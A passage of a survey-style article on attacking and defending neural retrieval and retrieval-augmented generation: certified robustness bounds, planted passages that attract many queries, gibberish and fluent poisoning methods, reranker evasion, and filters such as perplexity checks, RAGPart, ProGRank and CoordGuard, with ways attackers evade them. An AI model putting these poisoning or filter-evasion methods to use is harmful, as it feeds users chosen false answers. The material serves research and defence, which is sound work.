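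With β = 1 and six words visible, replacing 17 words (about 30 per cent) of a 58-word passage could raise its score by up to 0.89. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so at most one pair of neighbours in a ranked list can be that far apart. The published procedure for checking the guarantee includes α, so the share of documents with a valid guarantee may be far below 20 per cent.

The same doubt applies to a comparison in which RobustMask certifies the top ten for 58 per cent of queries and CertDR for 9.5 per cent. The two percentages are also for different kinds of attacker, since CertDR's can replace every word, but only with listed synonyms.

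RobustMask's results against actual attacks don't depend on the proof. On the 2019 TREC queries, hiding 60 per cent of the words cut the success rate of query stuffing against BERT from 92.9 to 33.3 per cent, and the success rate of synonym attacks from 78.6 to 33.3 per cent. Hiding 90 per cent cut the rates further, to 11.9 and 23.8 per cent, but the main table reports accuracy without attacks only for masking up to 60 per cent. Masking is therefore a promising practical defence, although the calculation behind its guarantee needs correcting.

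### Changes outside the guarantees

A top-K certificate does not protect the order within the top K, so an attacker could still move a page from tenth place to first. It also covers only documents already on the reranker's list. For vector-based search, *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) derives a guarantee that the top result stays on top, but the guarantee covers limited changes to the pixels of a query image, not changes to words.

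The masking bound compares documents position by position, so even a short insertion can fall outside it. Adding "cheap" to the front of "wind turbines make electricity" and cutting the last word gives "cheap wind turbines make", which differs from the original in all four positions. The researchers tested RobustMask by putting triggers at the start of passages and cutting the same amount of text from the end. The tests show how often these attacks worked, but the guarantee for a few replaced words does not cover these attacks.

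*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) handles insertions by deleting random words instead of masking them. If it deletes each word with a probability of 0.9 and an attacker adds two words, both disappear from 81 per cent of the copies. Those copies could equally have come from the original document. If scores range from 0 to 1, their average across all copies can therefore change by at most 0.19, the same limit as for two replaced words.

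This protection weakens quickly as insertions get longer. If an attacker adds 20 words, about the length of one of CRAFT's sentences, only 12 per cent of the copies (0.9²⁰) contain none of them, and the limit rises to 0.88.

Huang and colleagues tested their method on text classification, not ranking. The median guarantee covered two edits for short news items and film reviews, and eight for news articles averaging 385 words. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points. The method used 1,000 copies for each prediction and 4,000 more to calculate the guarantee.

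All of these proofs limit how far an altered document's score can move from the original's. A passage that an attacker writes from scratch has no original, so the proofs don't limit its score. In a separate use, masking can help filter such passages out of a collection, as in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025).

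## Passages planted to attract queries (from 2023)

An attacker who plants one passage in a dense retriever's collection can make it rank highly for thousands of queries, because the passage's single vector can lie close to many query vectors at once. Research on planted passages grew out of earlier work on text that scores as relevant to a query despite being unrelated to it.

### Semantic collisions

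In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) called such text a semantic collision, because a model treats it as equivalent to text with a different meaning. Most attacks on language models do the reverse, making a small change that keeps the meaning but alters the output.

Their search starts with a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary at each position. It adjusts the weights along the gradient, then uses beam search to replace each blend with a real word. An "aggressive" version ignores readability, and a "natural" version favours words to which a language model gives high probability. To keep the text off topic, the researchers barred the query's own content words and the 500 to 2,000 words that the model scored as most similar to the query.

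They tested the collisions on a reranker that combines BM25 with BERT's scores for single sentences. For each of 50 queries, they inserted collisions into news articles ranked between 900 and 1,000. Aggressive collisions moved 49.9 per cent of the articles into the top ten, and natural ones moved 12.3 per cent. A HotFlip search moved none there, so a test that relies on a weak search can miss a model's vulnerability.

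The ban on related words did not exclude all of them. In a separate test on detecting paraphrases, the collision for a question about cannabis oil contains the word "marijuana". Collisions made for one model also did not always fool another. Of the aggressive collisions made for one BERT paraphrase detector, 64.5 per cent also fooled a copy trained with a different random seed, but none fooled a detector built on RoBERTa, another pretrained model.

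### How one vector can match many queries

Each of those collisions served one query. To serve many, an attacker can maximise the average score over a group of n queries. With a dense retriever that uses the dot product, this simplifies to

(q₁ · p + q₂ · p + … + qₙ · p) / n = q̄ · p

where p is the planted passage's vector and q̄ is the average of the query vectors. The attacker only has to match one vector, however many queries are in the group.

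Suppose two unrelated queries have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has a genuine answer with the same vector as the query.

| Passage | Vector | Dot product with query 1 | Dot product with query 2 | Cosine with each query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to query 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Answer to query 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Planted, short vector | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
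| Planted, long vector | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0.71 and 0.71 |

With the dot product, the planted passage scores higher than both genuine answers because its vector is long. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length, so the planted passage scores lower than both. It could still rank above them if the queries pointed in nearly the same direction or if the genuine answers matched the queries less well.

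Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested nine retrievers. They found that models were more vulnerable to planted passages when they used the dot product rather than cosine similarity, and when their vectors were concentrated in one part of the space.

Some vectors, called hubs, attract many queries even without an attack. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) compared natural and planted hubs in a search engine that finds images from captions. No natural hub was the top result for more than 102 of the 25,000 test queries, but one planted image, made with 100 random queries, was the top result for more than 21,000. Text is harder to manipulate than images because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but must build a passage from whole tokens.

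### Building the passages

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, showed that the attack also works with text. Their white-box method has four steps:

1. Convert a set of training queries into vectors and sort them into groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each query in the group with the nearest average.
2. For each group, take a random 50-token passage and improve it with HotFlip. Each of 5,000 steps tries 100 shortlisted tokens at one random position.
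3. Insert the finished passages into the collection.
4. Run test queries that played no part in the first two steps. The attack succeeds on a query if at least one planted passage appears in the top 20.

The table gives success rates on Natural Questions, whose collection has about 2.7 million passages. Contriever is a dense retriever trained on unlabelled text, DPR is the retriever from Karpukhin and colleagues, and ANCE is another BERT-sized dense retriever.

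| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 planted passages | 50 planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| ColBERT, 250-token passages | 0.1% | 8.5% | 20.1% |

With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02 per cent of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the queries for every single-vector retriever.

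*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* mostly confirms these results, with one large discrepancy. For the further-trained Contriever, one planted passage succeeded on 48.4 per cent of queries, compared with 0.5 per cent in the original paper, which the researchers suspect is a typing error. They also cut the time needed to make a passage from four hours to 15 minutes by targeting the average vector of a batch of queries, as in the formula above, so that each step needs only one gradient.

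Vector length explains much of Contriever's weakness. The planted passages had much longer vectors than ordinary ones. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the dot product with cosine similarity, which ignores length, the success rate of the 50 passages fell from 99.4 per cent to zero. They had designed the passages for the dot product, though, so passages designed for cosine similarity might still work.

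Passages optimised on Natural Questions also worked in other collections. Fifty of them reached the top 20 for 94.1 per cent of queries about finance and 76.1 per cent of queries in SCIDOCS, a set of scientific papers. Most of the successes on SCIDOCS depended on passages aimed at other kinds of query, rather than on a resemblance between the test and training queries. When the researchers inserted only the planted passage that best matched the most similar training query, the rate on SCIDOCS fell to 25.2 per cent.

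The passages are gibberish with some topical words. One meant to attract basketball questions contains "rookie", "bulls" and "baskets". Another, meant to attract questions about who wrote or played songs, contains "hurricane", "murders" and "overdose". Wang and colleagues' token search had also found "hurricane".

Planted passages can also carry a message. When passages had to begin with a conspiracy claim about aircraft trails, a single passage reached the top 20 for 11.7 per cent of queries. With ten passages, the figure was 59.6 per cent.

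The same method failed on BM25. It produced passages such as 50 copies of "what", and none of them reached the top 20 for any test query. The passages made for Contriever didn't reach BM25's top 20 either. They hardly worked on other dense retrievers, with success rates below 0.5 per cent even when passages made for one version of Contriever were tried on the other.

An attacker rarely needs to reach every kind of query. Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that someone spreading a claim about a public figure wants to reach people who search for that figure. In one example, their attack keeps a sentence praising Voldemort and adds a string of tokens that attracts queries about Harry Potter. They found that planting very few passages, at most 0.0001 per cent of the collection (about nine in MS MARCO), was enough to reach the top results for most queries on a single subject. Reaching queries on all subjects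 took far more passages.

### Retrievers built from language models

Most of these early targets were BERT-sized models, but many current retrievers are adapted from large language models. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) ran the attack on six of these LLM-based retrievers and on two older designs. The table gives the share of test queries with at least one of 50 planted passages in the top 20 results.

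| Retriever | Type | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | BERT-style | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | BERT-style | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | Language model, general | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| Linq | Language model, general | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| GTE | Language model, general | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ReasonIR | Language model, reasoning | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
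| DIVER | Language model, reasoning | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | Language model, reasoning | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |

All six language-model retrievers were much harder to poison than Contriever, but not all were harder to poison than BGE-M3. Training for queries that need reasoning did not reliably help. Larger size did help within the Qwen3 family, where the attack success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1 per cent for the smallest retriever to 11.0 per cent for the largest.

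Nobody has explained why this HotFlip search never succeeded against GTE, and the model's developers have not published the details of its training. A different search might still succeed, as a better one did in the collision tests where HotFlip failed.

Passages made for one retriever almost never worked on another. The success rate was below 1 per cent for every pair of different models on all three datasets, even when the target was Contriever. Li and colleagues caution that this result covers only attackers who reuse passages unchanged. They did not train surrogate models, which earlier black-box attacks on rerankers relied on.

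### Strings with no words in them

A passage meant to attract many queries has to compromise between them. In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) targeted a single query instead and asked whether text with no readable content could outrank a genuine answer.

The search begins with 256 characters of filler, mostly colons. At each of 50,000 steps, it tries replacing the character at a random position with a random letter, digit or symbol. It keeps the change only if the new string has a higher cosine similarity to the query and contains no query term of three or more characters. The method needs the retriever's scores but not its gradient.

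The finished string then competes with the best judged passage, which is the highest-scoring passage among those that human assessors marked as relevant to the query. The string wins if

cos(q, string) > largest cos(q, d) over the relevant passages d

This test is demanding because it uses the retriever being tested to choose the competing passage. For the query "Do Vegetarians Get Enough Protein?", the retriever E5 scored a paper on protein intake in America at 0.837 and a string that includes "t4Vp +kgS" at 0.880.

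Gupta tested five single-vector retrievers on seven datasets, with 256 queries each. In 32 of the 35 retriever-dataset pairs, the strings scored higher on average than the best judged passages. In 28, the string's median rank in the full collection was first. The table covers four of the datasets, including FiQA (financial questions) and NFCorpus (medical articles), and gives the share of queries for which the string won. ColBERTv2, a late-interaction model, is not one of the five retrievers.

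| Retriever | SciFact | FiQA | NFCorpus | ArguAna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 97.7% | 91.7% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| BGE-base | 85.2% | 80.7% | 92.8% | 45.6% |
| Contriever | 95.6% | 90.6% | 99.0% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 84.0% | 68.8% | 92.6% | 42.2% |
| BGE-M3 | 82.4% | 67.6% | 94.1% | 19.1% |
| ColBERTv2 | 31.6% | 39.5% | 59.8% | 2.3% |

Vector length can't explain these results, because all five single-vector retrievers used cosine similarity. Two newer retrievers, Qwen3-Embedding and BGE-M3, resisted most passages aimed at groups of queries, but both usually scored a meaningless string made for one query higher than a real answer.

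The controls on SciFact show that the optimisation search was essential. Unedited filler, random strings and strings with the same number of random edits won for at most 1.6 per cent of queries, and their average ranks ranged from about 1,400 to 3,500 in a collection of 5,183 documents. Strings that repeated the query's terms won for at least 96.9 per cent, but BM25 almost always ranked them first too. BM25 never ranked an optimised string first on SciFact, so ordinary word matching doesn't explain why the optimised strings won.

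Fragments of query terms may still have helped, however, because the ban covers only complete terms and a retriever splits unfamiliar text into short tokens. When Gupta allowed only digits and symbols, the success rate on SciFact fell from 98.4 to 44.1 per cent for E5 and from 85.2 to 37.9 per cent for BGE-base. Letters therefore mattered a lot, but strings without them still succeeded surprisingly often.

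The genuine passages kept the higher average in three combinations, all on ArguAna, where the task is to find a counterargument. Gupta does not establish why. It may be because ArguAna's queries are whole arguments, averaging 193 words, so the ban excludes many more terms and a 256-character string has far more content to match.

The strings usually failed on retrievers other than the one they were made for. In tests with E5, BGE-base and Contriever, a string made for one model succeeded on another for at most 15.6 per cent of queries on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, NFCorpus, the rates ranged from 11.3 to 35.2 per cent.

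ColBERTv2 was more resistant, scoring the genuine passages higher on average on five of the seven datasets. Its late interaction needs a good match for each query token, which may be harder for a string to supply than one well-placed vector. A MiniLM cross-encoder scored the genuine passage higher in 94.4 per cent of sampled pairs. However, that test used existing strings, and Tamber and colleagues have shown that an attack can succeed when it searches for strings that fool the reranker directly.

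The method is impractical as an attack in most settings because it makes up to 50,000 scoring calls for one query and search engines rarely reveal their scores. Anyone who looked at the resulting text would also see that something was wrong. The collections were small, with at most 57,600 documents, and a larger one would contain more documents that could rank first. But collection size doesn't affect the comparison with the best judged passage, which shows that meaningless text can get a high similarity score.

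### Fluent passages

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents that a retriever finds. The attacker plants passages that read like ordinary text to make the model give a chosen false answer.

The attack takes the retriever's top passage for the query, adjusts its length to roughly 100 tokens and edits it, changing three tokens at a time. It looks for the version with the highest value of

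similarity to the query − 0.1 × max(0, perplexity − 50)

Perplexity below 50 carries no penalty. A version with a similarity of 0.80 and a perplexity of 52 scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so a version with a similarity of 0.70 and a perplexity below 50 would beat it. A language model then adds a sentence that states the false answer in the style of the passage.

Editing the passage first helps it keep a high rank when that extra sentence is added. When Qian added the sentence to unedited passages that had ranked first, only 38.2 per cent stayed in the top ten. With the editing, 84.6 per cent did. The edited passages had an average perplexity of 32.4, compared with 28.4 for genuine passages and 847 for Qian's version of the attack by Zhong and colleagues.

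The next table shows how well the attack on Contriever worked as the collection grew, with one planted passage for each target query. The last column gives the share of queries for which GPT-4 judged that the language model's response supported the false answer.

| Passages in the collection | Planted passage in top ten | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
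| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

Making the collection 210 times as large reduced retrieval of planted passages by only 12 percentage points. The figures for collections of 5 million passages or more come from a sample of 1,500 queries and have a margin of error of 2 to 2.5 points. False answers fell faster, perhaps because searching a larger collection returns better genuine passages alongside the planted one.

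Unlike the gibberish, these passages transferred well to other retrievers. Those made for Contriever reached the top ten for 72.8 per cent of queries with DPR, 61.4 per cent with ColBERTv2 and 64.7 per cent with a commercial model from OpenAI. This is not very surprising, because each passage began as a real text on the query's subject, and any competent retriever should rank such a text highly. The high score is therefore deserved, and the danger comes from the false sentence in the passage.

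### Does a reranker remove them?

In a two-stage system, a planted passage has to score well with the reranker as well as the retriever. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested how well a reranker protects a RAG system. They planted five passages per question. The retriever found 100 candidates, the reranker chose five, and a language model answered from those five.

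The rerankers were fine-tuned on ordinary questions and answers, without any attacks. The target question was also appended to every candidate before reranking. Many attacks paste the question into the planted passage, and this step gives every other candidate the same advantage. The protection therefore comes from the whole procedure, not just the reranker.

The table gives the share of Natural Questions for which the first sentence of the model's output contained the attacker's answer. The first five attacks are earlier, and the last two are new.

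| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM reranker | ELECTRA reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the language model | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| False text, not adapted to retrieval | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| Question followed by a false answer | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| Correct answer described as outdated | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| The same, rewritten by a language model | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
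| Text written for rerankers | 91.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| The same, with character changes | 82.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% |

The objection is right about the earlier attacks, some of which almost stopped working. Yang and colleagues wrote text for rerankers by telling GPT-4o to begin with the false answer, use the tone of an encyclopedia, add plausible context and leave out everything else. They then put the question in front of the text it produced. This attack needs no access to the reranker, yet with MiniLM it succeeded almost twice as often as the best earlier attack.

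The character changes do need access to the reranker's parameters. They altered about 1 per cent of the text, or five characters on average, and raised the success rate with MiniLM from 63.0 to 72.2 per cent. On MS MARCO, the full attack succeeded in 53.0 per cent of cases, compared with 25.2 per cent for the best earlier attack. Planting one passage instead of five lowered the full attack's success rate to 58.6 per cent on Natural Questions and 31.6 per cent on MS MARCO. Passages optimised for one reranker also worked against another. On HotpotQA, those optimised for MiniLM succeeded in 72.8 per cent of cases against MiniLM and 65.8 per cent against ELECTRA.

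Qian found smaller effects, both from adding a reranker and from attacking it. A MiniLM reranker lowered the share of planted passages in the top ten from 84.6 to 73.2 per cent, and the share rose to 79.4 per cent when the attacker included the reranker's score in the search for passages to plant. The attacker used the same reranker as the defender, and Qian did not repeat this test with larger rerankers.

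Fluent false passages are harder for rerankers to reject than gibberish. Rerankers are trained to give high scores to text that answers the query, and this training doesn't check whether the answer is true, so a confident false answer counts as relevant. A meaningless string that fools the retriever would also have to fool the reranker. Song and colleagues' collisions show that nonsense can raise a BERT reranker's scores, but those collisions were placed inside real articles that BM25 had already retrieved.

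## Detecting and filtering planted passages (from 2023)

Rerankers give high scores to fluent false answers, so a search system that accepts documents from strangers needs another way to find planted passages. Some filters check each passage on its own, while others compare a query's results with one another. Both kinds have stopped some attacks, but attackers have then written passages that evade them.

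### Perplexity filters

The simplest filter rejects text that a language model rates as improbable. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

where each p is the probability that the model gives a token after reading the ones before it. Suppose four tokens have the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256 and its fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. If the last token had a probability of one in a million instead, the perplexity would be about 89.

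HotFlip ignores whether its tokens fit together, so its text usually has a very high perplexity. Pathak and Sharma (2026) measured perplexity with GPT-2, an early language model, in *Coverage Is Not Containment*. The median was about 32,000 for HotFlip text and 41 for ordinary passages. A perplexity filter that rejected 1 per cent of ordinary passages caught all of the HotFlip text. They then wrote planted passages as normal sentences, with the query's wording followed by a false claim. These passages had a median perplexity of 33, and the filter caught none of them.

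Fluent planted passages can even look more natural than genuine ones. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), planted passages for Natural Questions had an average perplexity of 12.2, compared with 29.0 for genuine passages. But the genuine passages varied so much that a detector would rate a random planted passage as more suspicious than a random genuine one only 54.8% of the time (an AUC of 0.548), compared with 50% for guessing. On FiQA, a filter that removed high-perplexity passages missed every planted one, and a filter for low perplexity would have removed the most fluent genuine passages.

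An attacker can also lower the perplexity of a passage containing gibberish by adding fluent text. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) notes that a string made for the retriever often serves as a prefix to longer, fluent misinformation. If a 20-token string has a perplexity of 10,000 and the 180 tokens after it have a perplexity of 30, the whole passage has a perplexity of about 54. Measuring short stretches separately would expose the string, but not text that is fluent throughout.

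Text with low perplexity can still be unreadable to a person. *Adversarial Decoding* (2024) describes a filter that uses GPT-4o to check whether a text is readable. The filter caught the low-perplexity passages of an earlier attack, BEAST, with few false alarms, whereas a perplexity filter always rejected many genuine documents. But the readability filter could not catch passages from the paper's own attack without also rejecting a large share of genuine documents.

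### Detectors trained on known attacks

Another approach is to train a classifier on examples of attacked documents. *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (2023) provides a benchmark with tasks for judging documents individually and as a list. It compares trained classifiers with scores for spam, perplexity and grammatical acceptability. The classifiers were good at detecting the attacks in their training data but poor at detecting unfamiliar ones. Synonym attacks leave odd word choices and trigger attacks leave odd openings, so a classifier that has learned to detect one may miss the other.

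Detectors that need no training can have the same problem. RAGDefender groups passages by vocabulary and vector similarity, and its developers reported 94 per cent accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) tested it on fluent false evidence written by a language model, and RAGDefender removed only 27 to 38 per cent of the planted sentences. The two tests used different data and measures, so the different attack may not explain the whole gap.

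### Splitting and masking documents

*RAGPart & RAGMask* describes two defences against text that makes an otherwise irrelevant document retrievable. RAGPart relies on the fact that part of a document usually has a vector similar to that of the whole. In its main configuration, it works as follows:

1. Split each document into five fragments and turn each fragment into a vector.
2. Average the vectors of every set of three fragments, which gives ten vectors per document.
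3. Search ten times, using a different one of these vectors for each document each time.
4. Return the documents that appear most often in the ten lists.

Suppose a planted string gives one fragment a dot product of 0.9 with the query, while the other four fragments each have 0.1. Four of the ten sets leave out that fragment and score 0.1. The other six score (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.37. A genuine document that scores 0.6 throughout ranks above it in every search.

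Averaging vectors matters because the planted string can still dominate the result in a simpler version, which joins the text of three fragments and then computes one vector. The paper tested both versions against AdvRAGgen, a language model trained to paraphrase irrelevant documents so that they rank highly for a query. With Contriever on FiQA, the attack succeeded in 77 per cent of cases against the simpler version and 11 per cent against RAGPart.

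The paper also gives a condition under which RAGPart should keep planted documents out. With two poisoned fragments out of five, only three of the ten sets contain both, which is less than half. But this assumes that a set with just one poisoned fragment is harmless, which could be false if the planted string is strong enough.

RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs, then hides a few tokens at a time in each document and recomputes its similarity to the query. If hiding some tokens lowers the similarity by at least a set amount, δ, it removes them permanently. It then reranks the documents by their remaining text. This can remove a planted string, but also the words that answer the query.

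The next table gives results on Natural Questions. The clean columns show how often the retriever returned at least one relevant document, and the attack columns show how often it returned at least one document altered by AdvRAGgen.

| Retriever | Clean, no defence | Clean, RAGPart | Clean, RAGMask | Attack, no defence | Attack, RAGPart | Attack, RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 91% | 6% | 8% |
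| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 79% | 3% | 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 70% | 5% | 7% |

Both defences stopped most attacks, including AdvRAGgen, which a perplexity filter would miss because its passages had a lower perplexity (74) than clean documents (143). According to the paper's abstract, the defences preserve usefulness, but RAGPart cut ANCE's clean rate from 55 to 18 per cent. For RAGMask, the paper lists a mask length of one token in the clean tests and ten in the attack tests, so the two sets of results may not describe the same configuration.

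A smaller δ blocks more attacks but can also lower the clean rate. In a test on FiQA with ten-token masks, a δ of 0.01 cut attack success from 95 to 7 per cent and the clean rate from 74 to 66 per cent. A δ of 0.1 left the clean rate at 74 per cent, but 49 per cent of attacks succeeded.

When someone asks where Mount Everest is, neither defence can reject a document with the false claim that it is in Spain, because the document is relevant to the question even without an added string.

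### Probing gradients

If a passage's score depends on a few carefully chosen tokens, it should react erratically when something disturbs them. Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, test for this by disturbing each passage 20 times, hiding random tokens and switching off random parts of the network. Each time, they compute the gradient of the similarity score with respect to a small, fixed set of the retriever's parameters. They then calculate

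consistency = length of the average gradient / root-mean-square length of the gradients

If two runs both give the gradient (1, 0), the consistency is 1. If they give (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71, so the consistency is 0.71. The penalty is −log(consistency), or 0 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. Another penalty grows with the distance between the most deviant runs and the average. The new score is

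similarity − w × (consistency penalty + deviation penalty)

The weight w should concentrate the penalties on high-scoring passages, because only those can reach the top results. As printed, however, the formula hardly does this. It takes the sigmoid of the passage's cosine similarity minus a cut-off near the top of the list, and cosine similarities vary too little to change the weight much. A passage 0.1 above the cut-off gets a weight of 0.52, and one 0.4 below it still gets 0.40.

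The tests used 100 queries per dataset, each with 50 genuine passages mixed with planted ones. A language model answered each query from the five top-ranked passages. The table shows averages over three attacks. The clean score uses a different measure for each dataset, so it can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | False answers, no defence | False answers, ProGRank | Correct under attack, no defence | Correct under attack, ProGRank | Clean score, no defence | Clean score, ProGRank |
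|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 91.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 39.0% | 0.440 | 0.304 |
| Natural Questions | 75.6% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 38.2% | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| MS MARCO | 89.1% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 44.7% | 0.235 | 0.202 |

ProGRank removed the false answers, but the model still answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The clean gain on Natural Questions is within the reported spread of 0.106. When the attackers took ProGRank into account, the false-answer rate rose only to between 1.6 and 3.4 per cent. At least two of the three attacks used gradients to find their tokens, and ProGRank targets passages made this way. Yin and colleagues don't claim that all planted passages are unstable, and a false answer written in plain prose might be stable.

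The same tests show that a defence can do much worse outside its original setting. Besides its retriever training, *RAGuard* describes a filter that leaves out one retrieved document at a time, regenerates the answer, and measures how much the answer's meaning and the model's uncertainty change. In its own tests, the filter cut attack success to zero and kept recall in the top five within 0.03 of the clean level. In Yin and colleagues' tests, RAGuard left false answers in 31 to 39 per cent of cases, possibly because removing one planted passage changes little when several support the same answer. The filter is also slow, taking about 118 seconds per query compared with 4.7 for ProGRank.

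### Passages that agree too closely

An attacker who plants several passages for one query usually makes them support the same claim, so their vectors tend to be similar. *TrustRAG* (2025) therefore uses k-means to split a query's results into two groups and treats an unusually tight group as suspect. The language model then checks the remaining documents against information it learned in training.

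Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, a conference paper released in October 2026, propose CoordGuard, which looks for passages that resemble both one another and the query. For each pair of results, it computes

affinity = similarity of the two passages × the lower of their similarities to the query

If two passages have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and of 0.8 and 0.7 to the query, their affinity is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Two equally similar passages on another subject, with query similarities of 0.4 and 0.3, have an affinity of only 0.27. CoordGuard then subtracts the median affinity for that query and divides the result by the median distance of the affinities from that median. If the median affinity is 0.40 and the median distance is 0.05, the first pair gets (0.63 − 0.40) / 0.05 = 4.6. Pairs above 1 count as linked, and linked passages form groups. CoordGuard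 scores each group by its internal similarity, relevance and size, and picks the highest-scoring group.

One version always removes that group, while a gated version removes it only if its score is unusually high compared with scores from clean queries. Li and colleagues tested both on Natural Questions, with three planted passages and five results per query. The false-answer column covers only queries where at least one planted passage reached the top five.

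| Defence | Correct answers, no attack | False answers under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| RobustRAG | 21.6% | 51.2% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| CoordGuard, always removes a group | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| CoordGuard, strict gate | 30.2% | 26.7% |
| CoordGuard, looser gate | 31.5% | 33.1% |

RobustRAG generates an answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, which works when planted passages are a minority. Here, planted passages filled at least three of the top five places for 52.9 per cent of queries, so the combined answer often favoured the attacker.

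The always-on version of CoordGuard loses most of the benefit of retrieval. Without documents, the language model answered 15.5 per cent of questions correctly. Retrieval added 17.3 percentage points, and the filter removed 13.6 of them. The filter removed a group for about 90 per cent of clean queries because its threshold is relative to the other pairs in the same list, so even clean results usually contain a pair that exceeds it. On HotpotQA, the filter reduced accuracy on clean queries by only 1.6 points, while false answers fell from 73.5 to 30.9 per cent.

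A single planted passage cannot form a group. When Li and colleagues varied only the number of planted passages in the results, the always-on filter left false answers in 21.3 per cent of cases with one planted passage and 8.1 per cent with three. Attackers who chose passages to lower CoordGuard's score raised its false-answer rate from 18.0 to 21.9 per cent. Making the passages less coordinated raised it to 29.0 per cent. *GuardRAG* (2026) also assesses the structure of the group of retrieved passages, without extra training or calls to a language model.

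Qazi and colleagues assumed the opposite, that false evidence contradicts the evidence around it. Their method, GLAD, takes 20 pieces of evidence for a claim and removes the ten that are least similar to the others in vectors and vocabulary. It removed 70 to 86 per cent of the planted sentences. Removing ten pieces at random would catch about half.

They planted the sentences only in the evidence used to train a fact-checking model. With one retriever on LIAR-RAW, a set of political claims, this cut the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) from 0.266 to 0.133. TrustRAG raised it back to 0.226 and GLAD to 0.239. With no attack, the model scored 0.269 using GLAD, so the filter did not measurably lower its score. The attackers did not adapt their attack to GLAD.

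Both assumptions can hold because the mix of passages differed. Planted passages were often a majority of CoordGuard's five results, whereas Qazi and colleagues measured at most 35 per cent in the top ten. Planted passages stand out when they are a small group, but when they are the majority, the genuine passages become the outliers. An operator doesn't know in advance which case to expect.

### Spreading the passages out

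Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, designed an attack to avoid clustering filters. A language model writes genuine and false drafts about the query, and the attacker cuts both into chunks. The attack then replaces tokens in the genuine chunks to increase

spread = average distance between the chunks' vectors and their centre

It uses gradients from a surrogate retriever to shortlist tokens and keeps the candidates with the lowest perplexity. Finally, it joins each altered genuine chunk to a false one. The passages don't contain the query, so a filter that looks for the query's wording misses them too.

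The table compares CamoDocs with PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that includes the query in every passage. It gives the share of HotpotQA questions for which Llama-3.1-8B gave the attacker's answer, with ten planted passages per question.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting passages that contain the query | 7.6% | 75.2% |
| RobustRAG | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| Language-model filter | 60.0% | 71.2% |
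| Cross-encoder reranker | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| TrustRAG | 8.2% | 29.1% |

The spreading step accounts for most of the gain against TrustRAG. Without it, the attack succeeded in 11.5 per cent of cases, and with random token replacements, it succeeded in 16.3 per cent. On other datasets, CamoDocs had a much smaller advantage over PoisonedRAG against TrustRAG. It succeeded in 9.1 per cent of cases on Natural Questions, compared with 6.1 per cent for PoisonedRAG, and in 15.6 per cent on MS MARCO, compared with 12.4 per cent.

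The planted passages are not very fluent: their average perplexity was about 400, and one contains the phrase "outstanding instrumental role on Snapchat County scene". A perplexity filter might catch many of them, but it was not among the seven defences in the main comparison.

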